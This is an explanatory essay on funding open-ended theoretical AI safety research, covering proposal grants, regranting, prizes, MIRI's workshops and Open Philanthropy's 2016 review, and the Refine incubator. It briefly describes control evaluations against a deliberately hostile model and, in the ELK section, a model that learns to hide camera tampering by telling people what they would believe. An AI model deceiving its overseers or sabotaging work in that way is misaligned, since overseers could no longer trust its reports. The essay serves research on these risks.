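# Funding open-ended theoretical AI safety research: seminars, residencies and protected time

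## Why open-ended theory is hard to fund through proposals

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, an announcement from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), adds that the system should avoid harmful side effects and that people should keep oversight and control of it. Methods that work on today's models may stop working on more capable ones, so some researchers study the problem in general terms instead of testing one model after another.

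Theoretical AI safety research studies AI safety mainly through concepts, mathematics and argument, and secondarily through experiments on existing models. One branch, agent foundations, is the mathematical and philosophical study of what agents, goals and reasoning are, with the aim of helping alignment. Some theorists start with a settled question and try to answer it, but others are still looking for the question, which makes it harder for them to get funding.

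Researchers doing open-ended theory are looking for a framing, meaning a way of stating a problem that includes which objects to study, what to ask about them and what would count as success. For example, UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* states one worry, that an AI system might act in ways that endanger collective security, as two questions: how to prevent such actions even when a system attempts them, and how to design systems that do not attempt them.

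Researchers working on the first question assume the model is hostile and study its surroundings. Open Philanthropy, a large funder renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, describes one such method, the control evaluation. A red team writes an attack policy for the untrusted model, and a blue team builds a system for getting useful work out of it. The blue team succeeds if the work gets done without sabotage. Researchers working on the second question study the training process and its inductive biases, meaning its tendency to settle on some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. They would succeed by finding a good reason to believe that a trained system has no harmful goal. A complete answer to either question could leave the other unanswered.

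Both framings already exist, and people can write proposals within them. A fruitful framing can grow into a research agenda, which has a method and a connected set of questions that one or more researchers pursue for years. Open-ended theory comes before such an agenda exists.

### How a proposal grant works

A funder awards a proposal grant because it finds a written case for a stated project convincing. In July 2025, UK AISI launched a fund called the Alignment Project with other governments, companies and foundations. The fund followed the usual sequence, which UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* describes in detail.

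The fund published its research priorities and opened applications on 30 July, with a deadline of 10 September. Applicants wrote up to 500 words on the problem they meant to solve and how, up to 500 on deliverables and their dates, and up to 200 on the budget. Reviewers judged each application on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the strength of the team. They looked for a well-defined problem statement, clear objectives and expected outcomes, and "clear, tangible outputs". Shortlisted applicants had four weeks to develop a full proposal with an assigned expert, and a separate panel assessed it. The fund pays winners monthly in arrears, provided they report against milestones. At the end, winners submit a final report, and staff check whether the project met all the agreed outcomes.

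More than 800 applications came in from 466 institutions. UK AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, roughly one in thirteen.

Other funders similarly tie money to progress. Foresight Institute may pay its *Secure AI Grant* in instalments for longer or larger projects, with later instalments contingent on progress, and it expects regular updates against agreed milestones. A grantee who wants to continue after the money runs out has to make a new case for funding, and the natural evidence is whatever the first grant produced.

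Theoretical work can still win funding through proposals. The 60 winners include the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, who will apply mechanism design, the economics of rules and incentives, to the control of AI systems. Nobody knows what they will find, but they have a question and well-developed tools.

Suppose a researcher suspects that "goal" is the wrong concept for describing what AI systems do, and wants to find a better one. She can describe her dissatisfaction in 500 words, but she cannot give a well-defined problem or an honest timetable of deliverables, because finding the problem is the project. She can instead propose a smaller problem that she already knows how to finish. If she is funded, she has to work on that problem because her monthly payments depend on it.

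Few people can judge a vague theoretical proposal. In its guide to the 2025 call for technical proposals, Open Philanthropy set a high bar for foundational work on agency and for "new moonshots", meaning entirely new agendas for aligning superintelligent systems. Its staff warned that they "may lack the expertise to distinguish useful proposals from off-target proposals" and encouraged applicants with another option to take it. Open Philanthropy also acknowledges in its *Request for Proposals* (2025) that the whole list of 21 research areas leans towards what the evaluators know. Smaller and more general funds have the same problem. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports 42 awards from 654 applications, with some refused because the evaluators could not examine the ideas deeply enough to feel comfortable backing them.

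Renewal adds another difficulty because it favors legible output, meaning results that an outsider can count or judge quickly, such as papers, code and job placements. A theorist who spends a year trying three framings and discarding them all may have had a good year, but in a renewal application it looks much like an idle one. Anyone who expects to need a second grant therefore has a reason to pick a topic that yields papers on schedule. AFFINE, a month-long seminar with no required output, is based on a similar argument about incentives. The argument is plausible, but it doesn't show how many researchers change topic for this reason.

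Open Philanthropy tried to ease the first of these problems. For moonshots, it expected to consider "planning grants" of three or six months, in which the grantee would write up the idea in more depth, talk to advisers, look for partners and occasionally run a small pilot. These grants give researchers time to work out how to describe an idea, but they must still produce a proposal at the end.

### Why a donor might refuse anyway

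Donors have limited money, and the most obvious explanation for a proposal that nobody can follow is that it has no substance. Open Philanthropy's staff also had reasons for doubt beyond their own failure to understand the work. They wrote that the study of agency "has historically exerted an intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability", and they described past progress as extremely difficult and divorced from real AI systems. They had also tried to evaluate such work, commissioning expert reviews in 2016 of the agent-foundations research of MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

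So the theorist's complaint and the donor's complaint fit the same facts. Reviewers will turn down some good framings if these take years to show their worth, but if most attempts at new framings lead nowhere, they are right to turn down most of them. A review panel cannot tell from the application whether a new framing will prove good or lead nowhere.

### A donor who paid without judging the research

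Ryan Kidd's *Why I funded PIBBSS* (2024) explains why he still gave $25,000 to PIBBSS, a fellowship that brings researchers from other sciences into AI safety. Kidd helps to run MATS, a ten-week programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with established mentors.

PIBBSS mainly supports "blue sky" research, which he thinks often has a low chance of success but could be critical if things go worse than he expects, for example if simple alignment methods fail or AI capabilities jump suddenly. It could also matter if there is more time left than he thinks. He would not want the entire field to do this kind of research, and prefers the mix at MATS, about half basic and half applied. But AI companies and MATS already cover the other kinds, so an extra dollar does more for blue sky research. He also argues that the field needs "Connectors", who link exploratory theory to experiment and sometimes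 start new lines of research. He thinks they take 12 to 24 months to develop, and that ten weeks at MATS is too short.

Kidd said he did not really know how to evaluate the research itself and would rather defer to experts, in this case PIBBSS. He also said he had not examined how PIBBSS selects applicants. He worried that it was drifting towards mainstream interpretability (the study of what goes on inside trained models), and he thought his donation changed little, given the programme's size. He gave the minimum the project would accept, partly to leave other donors time to look at it.

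He was persuaded by a place in a portfolio together with a track record of work he could name, such as Adam Shai's work on interpretability and Gabriel Weil's proposal to hold AI companies liable under tort law. He therefore still relied on legible output, assessed across the programme as a whole.

Nora Ammann, who co-founded PIBBSS and had led it until that June, conceded in her reply to Kidd that after two years she had not been entirely happy with the concrete research output, which supports the sceptical donor's case. She had seen many intriguing theoretical ideas come to nothing because they lacked feedback that would force them to connect with something real. She wanted PIBBSS to take ideas from the earliest stages of readiness to a middle stage, where they have some legible evidence and can be judged on their merits. Proposal grants start to work at about that middle stage.

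Researchers disagree about how quickly theoretical work needs feedback. Adam Scholl objected in the same discussion that he could hardly imagine Darwin, Carnot or Shannon describing their work as dependent on immediate feedback from present-day systems. Lucas Teixeira, the research director of PIBBSS, replied that he would be surprised if Carnot or Shannon had gained nothing from the industrial advances of their day. Both accept that new theory needs contact with the world, but they differ on how quick and recognisable that contact has to be. This matters to donors because slow and unfamiliar feedback leaves them with nothing to judge for years.

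### Other ways of deciding

Alternatives to proposal grants change who makes the decision or when they make it. Several are hosted programmes, in which an organiser gives selected researchers a place to work, company and often a stipend for a fixed period. In a residency, participants do their own research on site for anything from weeks to years. Protected time is the general term for paid time with no set deliverable.

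| Form | Who decides what | When the topic becomes fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted meeting | Organisers choose whom to invite | During the meeting, or never |
| Taught seminar | Organisers choose participants and teaching | Teachers plan the material; participants find their own questions later |
| Residency | Organisers choose people, often with a rough direction | During the stay |
| Long appointment | An institution chooses a person for several years | Whenever the researcher likes, and it may change |
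| Regranting | A donor chooses a person, who then chooses recipients | When regrantor and recipient agree |
| Prize | A sponsor chooses the question, and judges rank the answers | Before the work starts |
| Lottery | Reviewers screen proposals, and chance picks among the survivors | Before the draw |

Regranting gives individuals with good contacts a budget to spend on their own judgement. Kidd made his PIBBSS grant this way, through the platform Manifund. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) reports that 13 regrantors gave away $2 million in 2025, and argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will beat a professional grantmaker's last $100,000, because each person knows a few opportunities that others miss. Manifund's favourite example is the $143,000 that four regrantors, including Kidd, gave in August 2023 to start Timaeus, a group that applies a branch of mathematics called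 singular learning theory to alignment. Timaeus later merged into Resolution, a much larger organisation. Treating the grants as if they had bought shares, Manifund values them at $7.6 million, more than it has spent on regranting altogether. That figure depends on what a later funder chose to pay, and Manifund picked the case because it went well. The example shows that regrantors can spot a group early, but not how often they do.

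A prize pays researchers after they have done the work. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small theoretical group, offered prizes for ideas on "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK), which means getting a model to answer straightforward questions honestly when it has the information to do so. For example, a model that predicts the rest of a video from its start may have information showing that somebody tampered with the camera. If people train it on answers that look right to them, it may learn to give the answer a human viewer would believe instead of reporting the tampering. *Prizes for ELK proposals* required an entry to survive every counterexample ARC had published, including nine awkward properties that the model's internal picture of the world might have. A strategy that could fail only through a new counterexample earned $5,000. The top prize of $50,000 was for an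 idea that was unfamiliar and especially promising, or one that took a new idea to break.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won the top prize. ARC had said that a major purpose was to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing, and by that measure 197 proposals seems respectable. But the contest was possible only because ARC had already defined the problem, so entrants knew what they had to build and what would make it fail. If a sponsor leaves the question open and rewards any good work, the judges face the same difficulty as a grant panel a few months later, and the entrants work unpaid in the meantime.

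A lottery addresses a narrower problem. Reviewers reject the hopeless proposals and a random draw decides among the rest, which makes sense when reviewers can recognise nonsense but cannot rank what remains. An odd but sound idea that survived the screening would have the same chance as a fashionable one. Applicants still have to write a proposal, though, so a lottery does not help a researcher who has no question yet. Comparing winners with losers afterwards could also show the effect of the funding, since in a fair draw they differ only by luck.

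Every option in the table needs a funder. The organiser of a seminar or residency can spare participants from writing proposals, but then has to write one for the whole programme, and the donor wants to know what earlier rounds produced. This still helps, because a programme can spread its risk over twenty people and needs only a few of them to succeed. But it also puts pressure on organisers to favour participants whose success will be visible by the next fundraising round.

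### Money in late 2026

Funding for AI safety has grown sharply. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track for over $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest of public figures and best guesses, gives estimates of $350 million from Longview Philanthropy and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation this year. Its estimates for all funders add up to around $1.8 billion, with some double counting where one funder pays another.

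None of these totals separates theory from other work, but two grants give some idea of the scale. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, led by Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at UK AISI. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is outright and $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. The money covers experiments as well as theory. A further $10 million will help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July, to draw top mathematicians into AI safety. Hemmadi (2026) reported in September that his Mathematical AI Safety Institute is to develop methods for quantifying the risks. Together, the two grants come to about a sixth of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit this year. Public funding looks less certain. The Alignment Project awarded £27 million in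 its first round, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely.

Theory can attract large sums when it comes with a well-known leader and a plan. Resolution argues that AI systems can now make real progress in theory, and that theorists have more ways of checking an answer than people who chase scores in experiments. This holds for proofs, but a proof can't settle whether a new framing is any good.

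More money may even make the shortage of judges worse. Coefficient Giving (2026) advertised in the spring for more than ten grantmakers and senior generalists and described itself as "acutely capacity-constrained". It has simplified its procedures so that a typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the lead investigator, and it approved Tsimerman's grant 12 days after the first conversation. Such fast decisions suit applicants whose reputation a grantmaker can check quickly. An unknown theorist with a half-formed idea asks for little money, but a grantmaker has to read a great deal to judge the application.

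### What one could count

People who run or fund these programmes can point to several kinds of output. Papers are the easiest to count but the most likely to miss a change in how someone thinks. A new research agenda is closest to the purpose of open-ended theory, but it may take years to appear and may need an expert to recognise it. Careers are simple to track by checking whether participants went on to work in AI safety. New organisations are rarer, and Manifund's sum for Timaeus shows how easily people reduce their value to the amount of money raised.

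All of these share a weakness, because a programme that selects able, motivated people will have able, motivated alumni whatever it does with them. The useful measure is the programme's counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. If places can't be assigned by lottery, one of the better ways to estimate this effect is regression discontinuity, which compares applicants just above the admission cutoff with those just below, assuming the two groups were nearly alike before admission.

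## MIRI: research workshops and a funder's review of the results

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, which began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. For much of its first twelve years it mainly tried to persuade people that advanced AI could be dangerous. In early 2013 it took its present name and turned to technical research, most of it in agent foundations. At the end of that year it had only one full-time researcher, Eliezer Yudkowsky, so most of the mathematics had to come from people who worked elsewhere.

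MIRI brought in outside researchers through workshops. The first, in November 2012, was an experiment in which Yudkowsky spent a week on one problem with Paul Christiano of UC Berkeley and with Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász of Google. MIRI was pleased enough with the result to plan a second, much longer workshop (MIRI, 2013), and it held five in 2013. It hoped to use the workshops to find people to hire, introduce others to its research agenda and make progress on open problems. It chose mathematics partly because, as it argued in its strategy for the year, a mathematician can quickly grasp a clearly stated problem and enjoy working on it without sharing MIRI's worries about AI (MIRI, 2013).

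| Workshop | Participants | Length | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | 4 | 1 week | Core of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic" |
| April 2013 | 12, of whom 5 stayed throughout | 3 weeks | An improved version of that result; "Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma" |
| July 2013 | 8 | 1 week | A proof that one way of learning mathematical truths has a serious flaw |
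| September 2013 | 11 | 1 week | A list of well-posed problems in decision theory, and some new toy problems |
| November 2013 (Oxford) | 11 | 1 week | Partial results that fed into the next workshop |
| December 2013 | 13 | 1 week | Seven short technical reports |

MIRI's *2013 in Review* gives most of these figures. Between June and December MIRI received 227 serious applications. It judged 60 of the applicants promising, and 23 of those attended a workshop that year. About half of the 23 were people MIRI hardly knew. In total, 35 researchers took part in 2013. Fifteen had a PhD, three held a faculty post, and almost all were under 30. Each workshop opened with a day or two of tutorials on the open problems, which the participants then worked on. When MIRI asked first-time participants how happy they were that they had come, the median score was 8.5 out of 10.

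### Two results and how they came about

Both results that became papers concern programs that reason about themselves or each other. Suppose an AI relies on mathematical proof and is about to replace itself with an improved version. Before the switch, it should be able to show that whatever the new version proves is true. But a consistent formal system can show this only for systems weaker than itself, so each version would have to use a weaker formal system than the one before. MIRI called this the Löbian obstacle, after the logician Martin Löb.

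Alfred Tarski proved a related theorem in the 1930s. No consistent language above a certain expressive power can define its own truth, because it could then form a sentence that amounts to "this sentence is false". Christiano's idea was to replace truth with probability. He wanted a system that assigns a probability P(φ) to every sentence φ, including sentences about P itself, and that knows its own probabilities in the following sense:

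If a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1.

In words, whenever the probability of φ lies strictly between a and b, the system is certain that it does. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (Yudkowsky, 2013) illustrates this with the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." If the system gives the sentence 20%, it is certain that the probability is below 30%, which makes the sentence true, so it should have given 100%. If it gives 40%, it is certain that the sentence is false, so it should have given 0%. That leaves 30%, which causes no contradiction because the rule covers only values strictly between two bounds. The system is certain that the probability lies between 29.99% and 30.01%, but not which side of 30% it is on. A fixed-point theorem shows that some assignment of probabilities obeys the rule for all sentences at once.

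The theorem doesn't show how to compute such an assignment, and Yudkowsky wrote that nobody had yet worked out whether the result overcame the Löbian obstacle. One reader of the draft noticed that the main theorem was trivial as written, but this was because of a missing symbol, and the proof did establish the stronger claim. Two other readers tried to apply the result to decision theory and found the rule too weak to guide a choice.

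Christiano had the idea before the workshop. According to Yudkowsky, the group spent the week proving that version after version of it either could not work or would not help with self-modifying AI. A day after the workshop was supposed to end, they reached a version that looked sound. Christiano was getting very quick feedback on the mathematics, but nobody in the room could test whether the result would matter for a real AI system.

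The other paper is about the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In the paper, the players are computer programs that can read each other's code. A program written to cooperate only with exact copies of itself would defect against one that differs by a single space. The paper's program instead cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects.

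Löb's theorem shows that two such programs cooperate, even though it looks as if each would wait for the other and then defect. By this theorem, a formal system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S. Let S be the statement that both programs cooperate. If S is provable, each program will find the proof and cooperate, which makes S true. The system can prove this implication, so by the theorem it can also prove S, and both programs find the proof and cooperate. A program that always defects can't exploit them, because no sound proof exists that it will cooperate. This argument assumes the programs have as much time as they need to search for proofs, but Andrew Critch, who attended the April workshop, later extended it to programs with limited resources.

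Patrick LaVictoire, then at the University of Wisconsin, had started on this problem before the April workshop. According to MIRI's *Research Workshops*, the participants improved on his earlier work, which led to the paper. So in both cases someone arrived with an idea and the others helped make it work. At least for the first result, they also arrived with a framing, since Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had already worked on the Löbian obstacle in 2009. The two papers are good evidence that one to three weeks of working together can speed up progress on a half-formed idea, but little evidence about whether a workshop can help someone who has no question yet.

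### Twenty-seven workshops

MIRI lists 27 workshops between November 2012 and July 2018, and only the entries for the first two name a finished paper. This makes the workshops look worse than they were, because the list is not a full record of publications and many of the later meetings were weekend introductions to the field for newcomers. Some entries mention technical reports, and the six introductory workshops of 2015 led mostly to posts on a research forum.

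Participants were also slow to write up their results. Fallenstein's *Results from MIRI's December workshop* (2013) explains that earlier results had taken a long time to appear even as drafts. In December 2013 the group therefore set aside time during the workshop and in the days after it to write quick, rough reports, and it produced seven. A count of papers at the end of that year would have reflected writing habits as much as research.

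MIRI thought it had published about as much research of this kind in 2013 as in the previous twelve years combined, though it added that Yudkowsky alone had done far more unpublished work in those years. Participants did less independent work on its problems after they went home than it had hoped. It also found that people could spend all day on mathematics very close to its interests and produce nothing useful to it, and that those who thought of the work as AI safety did better. This casts some doubt on the plan of giving well-defined problems to mathematicians who don't share the concern about AI safety.

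Recruitment went better. Nate Soares, then at Google, taught himself the necessary mathematics from MIRI's list of recommended courses, attended the December 2013 workshop and became MIRI's executive director in 2015. The attendance lists also include Jan Leike, Ethan Perez and Evan Hubinger, who all went on to do alignment research at AI companies, though they may well have done so without the workshops.

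### The review of 2016

By 2016 MIRI was spending a little under $2 million a year and wanted to grow. Open Philanthropy considered a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more full-time researchers. It tried to judge MIRI's existing research rather than a proposal for new work.

Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for its most noteworthy results of the previous 18 months and received five. One was about reflection, meaning a formal system's reasoning about itself. The other four were about logical uncertainty, meaning how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that take too much computation to check.

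- "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL", by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, made a theorem prover (software that builds and checks proofs) reason about its own kind of proof.
- "Optimal Predictors", by Vadim Kosoy, was an unfinished draft.
- "Inductive Coherence" gave a method for assigning probabilities that respects the logical relations between statements.
- "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays" gave a method for predicting the results of computations that may take longer and longer to finish.
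- The fifth result, on logical induction, was not yet written up.

Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection that favoured newer staff, because it wanted to know what one more employee would add. It also wanted to avoid older work that Christiano might have co-written, since he was now one of its advisers. As a result, the review covered neither of the two workshop papers.

Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei took part as technical advisers. Open Philanthropy also commissioned seven computer science professors and a graduate student as outside reviewers. Two advisers and two outside reviewers assessed each of the first four papers, except the theorem-prover paper, for which Open Philanthropy found only one outside reviewer with the right background. Only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, assessed the logical induction result, which MIRI had asked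 them to keep confidential. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda, and the process ended with a day-long meeting. Christiano, Steinhardt and Dewey had all attended MIRI workshops in 2013, which suggests that few people could judge this work.

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress and that its agenda had little potential to reduce risks from AI compared with other research it might fund, though it called the second judgement particularly tentative. Reviewers generally found the papers "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The advisers compared the total output with what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years, and thought a supervised student would do substantially better. They also agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years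 through deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data. Deep learning has since produced all the leading AI systems, so that objection is stronger now.

### What the reviewers objected to

In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), one outside reviewer saw no reason to want the particular properties chosen in "Inductive Coherence". The algorithm takes doubly exponential time, and the reviewer suspected that nobody could ever determine how close its current estimate was to its final one. Such an estimate would be of little use to someone who has to make a decision today. Another outside reviewer wanted natural examples in which the new method gave sensible probabilities and older methods did not.

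One of Open Philanthropy's advisers went further and questioned the link with safety. "Inductive Coherence" guarantees that a system will reason well eventually. A system that meets this guarantee can still be dangerous if it is currently certain of something false and would correct itself only with more computing time. A system that misses a pattern can be safe if it knows that it is uncertain. The adviser preferred research that starts from a flaw in an existing method, such as work on Q-learning, a standard training algorithm. Researchers had found that it systematically overestimates how good a situation is and developed a version that corrects this.

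"Asymptotic Convergence" fared worst in the review. An outside reviewer found gaps in the proof of the main theorem but suspected that the authors could fix them with considerable effort. The reviewer also thought that assuming unlimited computing power was nearly self-defeating, because the question the paper addressed arises only because computing power is limited.

The experts disagreed even on matters within their expertise. One outsider estimated that a junior professor or postdoc could reproduce the results of "Asymptotic Convergence" in a couple of weeks and would need a month or two to write a correct proof. The other thought any competent graduate student could derive the results in a day or two.

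They disagreed about the theorem-prover paper for a different reason. Its outside reviewer called it an important milestone and guessed that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. The two advisers agreed it was a real step but doubted its relevance, because they expected future AI systems to reason mostly by rules of thumb rather than by proving theorems. One still rated it about as promising as other proposed safety research, while the other rated it less promising than usual. An expert in logic can judge whether a proof is hard, but nobody had much experience judging which mathematics would matter for AI systems that did not exist yet.

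### MIRI's reply

Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, accepted many of the criticisms. He agreed that "Inductive Coherence" lacked natural examples and that "Asymptotic Convergence" was fairly easy to come up with, and his colleague Jessica Taylor published clarifications of the latter's proof. But he thought the reviewers had missed something by judging the two papers separately. One paper's method respects logical relations between statements, and the other's learns statistical patterns, such as each digit of π turning up about a tenth of the time. The simple ways of doing these two things turned out to be incompatible. MIRI found that conflict more interesting than either paper, and trying to resolve it led MIRI to logical induction.

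Soares said MIRI was not looking for usable algorithms. The best existing accounts of ideal reasoning could not run on any computer, so even a doubly exponential algorithm was progress. He answered the objection that real systems will use rules of thumb by saying that an approximation of something that wouldn't work probably won't work either. He praised research like Q-learning but expected the machine learning community to do it without MIRI. He said his main disagreement with the advisers was that he was more pessimistic than they were about making very capable AI safe without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and more optimistic that basic research could change what kind of AI people build first.

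Yudkowsky had objected to the standard of judgement before the reviews began. He thought that progress in AI safety consists mostly of conceptual clarity, and that the techniques people eventually use will have cores so simple that a reviewer will think "Oh I could have thought of that". On this view, a difficult proof may only show that MIRI is still confused. He has a point, since many good concepts look obvious afterwards. But a donor would struggle to judge an easy result, because it could mean that the researchers have found a simple core or nothing much.

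Soares had also written down what he expected the reviewers to think. For "Inductive Coherence" he put 60% on a lukewarm response from outsiders and 20% each on a good and a bad one. For "Asymptotic Convergence" he expected complaints that the paper ignored standard simplifications, and reviewers did make them. He gave the theorem-prover paper only a 10% chance of a good response from outsiders, but it impressed its reviewer more than any of the other papers did. He also said he would be quite surprised if reviewers found serious technical flaws. MIRI could therefore foresee much of the criticism, but it could not reliably judge which of its papers would impress other people.

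### The grants and the part played by logical induction

Open Philanthropy declined to give $1.5 million a year and recommended $500,000 for one year. It felt it could have defended any annual figure from nothing to $1.5 million. Much of its case for giving anything did not depend much on the quality of the five results. MIRI had described the problem of aligning AI with human values in detail when few others did, it thought differently from the rest of the field, and its senior staff had spent a lot of time on the review. Open Philanthropy also gave weight to its own uncertainty. Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these topics longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. To renew the grant after two years, Open Philanthropy expected to need a stronger and more easily evaluated case for the research, impressive results from MIRI's newer work on machine learning,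 or some other new benefit.

Open Philanthropy changed its mind sooner than that. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) announced $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year, intended to cover about half of MIRI's budget. The first reason it gave was that an unnamed machine learning researcher had reviewed the logical induction work very positively.

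"Logical Induction", by Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues, defines what it means to reason well about mathematical claims that nobody has had time to check. One such claim is that the 10^100th digit of π is 7. Ordinary probability theory allows only 0 or 1, since the answer follows from the definition of π, but a sensible person would say about one in ten. The paper treats probabilities as prices in a market, where a share in a claim pays one dollar if the claim turns out to be true. The prices count as reasonable if no trader who uses a reasonably fast strategy and risks only a limited amount can make unlimited profits from them over time. If the market kept pricing claims like the one about π at 20 cents, a trader could keep selling them and profit without limit, so the price has to come down. The paper proves that an algorithm can meet this standard, but the algorithm is far too slow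 for practical use.

Open Philanthropy said its reviewer was interested in AI safety, was rated outstanding by at least one of its close advisers, and had an outstanding reputation in machine learning generally. It had not previously found anyone who fitted this description comparably well and was as excited about MIRI's technical work. On balance, its advisers' opinions still left it sceptical, but the claim that MIRI's research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable" now seemed much more robust. It said it would not normally make such a grant for this reason alone, but it had also made more grants in AI safety by then, so a large one to MIRI would look less like a special endorsement.

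One strong result and one respected reader had thus changed the funder's view more than about 100 hours of study and discussion. This can be a sound way to decide if most of the value of open-ended theory lies in a few rare successes, because one excellent judge's enthusiasm may then be better evidence than the average of twelve opinions. But a funder who consults enough people will probably find an enthusiast even for poor work. The review also concerned the quality of the mathematics at least as much as its use for safety, which the advisers had doubted most.

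When Open Philanthropy ran its main review, MIRI had presented logical induction only in a confidential talk to two people. A funder who read only the published papers would have seen two modest results and missed logical induction, which came from combining them.

The two earlier papers came out of workshops. The workshops contributed to logical induction less directly, by helping to bring its authors together. Garrabrant, Taylor, Critch and Soares had each attended one while still at a university or company, and all four later joined MIRI's staff. As salaried staff, they could then follow up two unimpressive papers because the conflict between the papers looked interesting. Open Philanthropy later recommended a further $2,652,500 over two years. According to Good Ventures, the foundation that supplied much of Open Philanthropy's money, MIRI planned to spend the grant on alignment research,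 a summer fellows programme, internships and workshops for computer scientists.

### MIRI turns to policy

In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would prioritize policy and public communication over research. Its leaders had concluded that alignment research, including their own, was very unlikely to succeed before somebody built dangerously capable AI, and that they could do more good by arguing for an international halt to its development. They had not decided that agent foundations was worthless. The agent foundations team left MIRI later that year, and several members continued as independent researchers.

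## Refine: a three-month incubator for new research agendas

MIRI's workshops mostly gave outside mathematicians problems that MIRI had already framed. In 2022 Adam Shimi, a researcher at Conjecture, a young AI safety company in London, set a harder goal for a programme called Refine. He wanted participants to bring unusual ideas and develop their own research agendas, as different as possible from existing ones.

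### The case for more approaches

Shimi worked on what he called conceptual alignment, roughly the same as theoretical AI safety research. In Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022), he argued that the field had too few independent approaches. None of the existing ones looked to him like a complete solution, but he expected many to be "productive mistakes", wrong answers that other people can build on. He also thought the history of science showed that hard discoveries often come from evidence gathered by people with many different approaches, which someone may later combine.

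Shimi blamed the shortage partly on how people entered the field. Most newcomers learned from an established researcher, and they picked up that person's "ontological commitments" (assumptions about what kinds of things the problem involves) along with the skills. This made it hard for them to see the problem any other way. MATS, then called SERI MATS, worked through such apprenticeships. Newcomers without a mentor got almost no feedback, because it came mainly from asking researchers, and they usually didn't know any. Shimi also thought people mistakenly believed the work required things like knowing all the literature, mastering mathematics and philosophy, or having a background in machine learning.

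The argument about mentors is plausible, but it rests on Shimi's own knowledge of a small field. He did not compare researchers with and without mentors.

### Three months of ideas and feedback

Refine ran from August to October 2022, starting in France for administrative reasons and then moving to Conjecture's offices in London. It paid for travel and housing, plus a stipend advertised at about $3,000 a month after tax. Participants did not have to work on Conjecture's research or stay in touch afterwards.

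The money came from the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker that got about 45% of its funding from Open Philanthropy that year. Five stipends for three months come to roughly $45,000, and the whole programme must have cost much more. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a report on the fund's grants, lists $234,121 to Jessica Cooper in March 2022 to try out a London organisation that aimed to multiply the number of AI safety researchers by ten. Refine grew partly out of a plan for an independent lab that Shimi had made with Cooper, so this grant may have paid for it, but the entry does not mention Refine.

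Shimi looked first for persistence and resourcefulness, then for access to strange ideas, and only then for an understanding of alignment. He chose Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Chin Ze Shen, Tamsin Leake, Linda Linsefors and Paul Bricman. Four came from continental Europe and one from Southeast Asia. Two already knew the field well, two had thought about alignment a lot on their own, and one was fairly new to it.

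Before Refine began, the group read five posts by established researchers with different views of the alignment problem. The plan was then to spend two weeks on how sciences make progress and what makes alignment hard to study, followed by ten weeks of research in short cycles. In each cycle, a participant would explore an idea and discuss it with Shimi, looking for its assumptions, interesting parts and failings. If they saw no good way to continue, or the idea turned out not to matter for alignment, the participant wrote it up and started on something else. Otherwise, the next cycle took up the questions the discussion had raised.

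Shimi described himself as a generalist mentor, someone who can see value and problems in almost any approach. He hoped this would give participants feedback without tying them to an existing agenda. He also worried that constant judgement would wear them down, so he planned to evaluate them only during selection and after the programme ended.

Participants still had to write, and their first day for writing blog posts came after only a week of reading, according to Shimi's *Refine's First Blog Post Day*. Shimi's *Refine's Third Blog Post Day/Week* explains that in mid-September he was mostly pushing them to produce and improve ideas, and that he planned to focus much more on legibility in October. Refine was also going to help them apply for grants or jobs. They therefore had about two months before they had to start preparing their ideas for outsiders, including the funders who would read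 their proposals.

### None out of five

Shimi wanted Refine to produce more researchers like Paul Christiano, Vanessa Kosoy, Evan Hubinger, John Wentworth and Steve Byrnes, each known for a distinctive approach to alignment. A few weeks after the programme ended, he scored it zero out of five in *What I Learned Running Refine* (Shimi, 2022).

Two participants were pursuing their own research ideas, but these were not radically different from established approaches. One was still developing an idea. Another had found a neglected opportunity in field-building (helping others enter or work in the field). The last felt they needed to learn more before working on alignment directly. Shimi did not say which participant was which.

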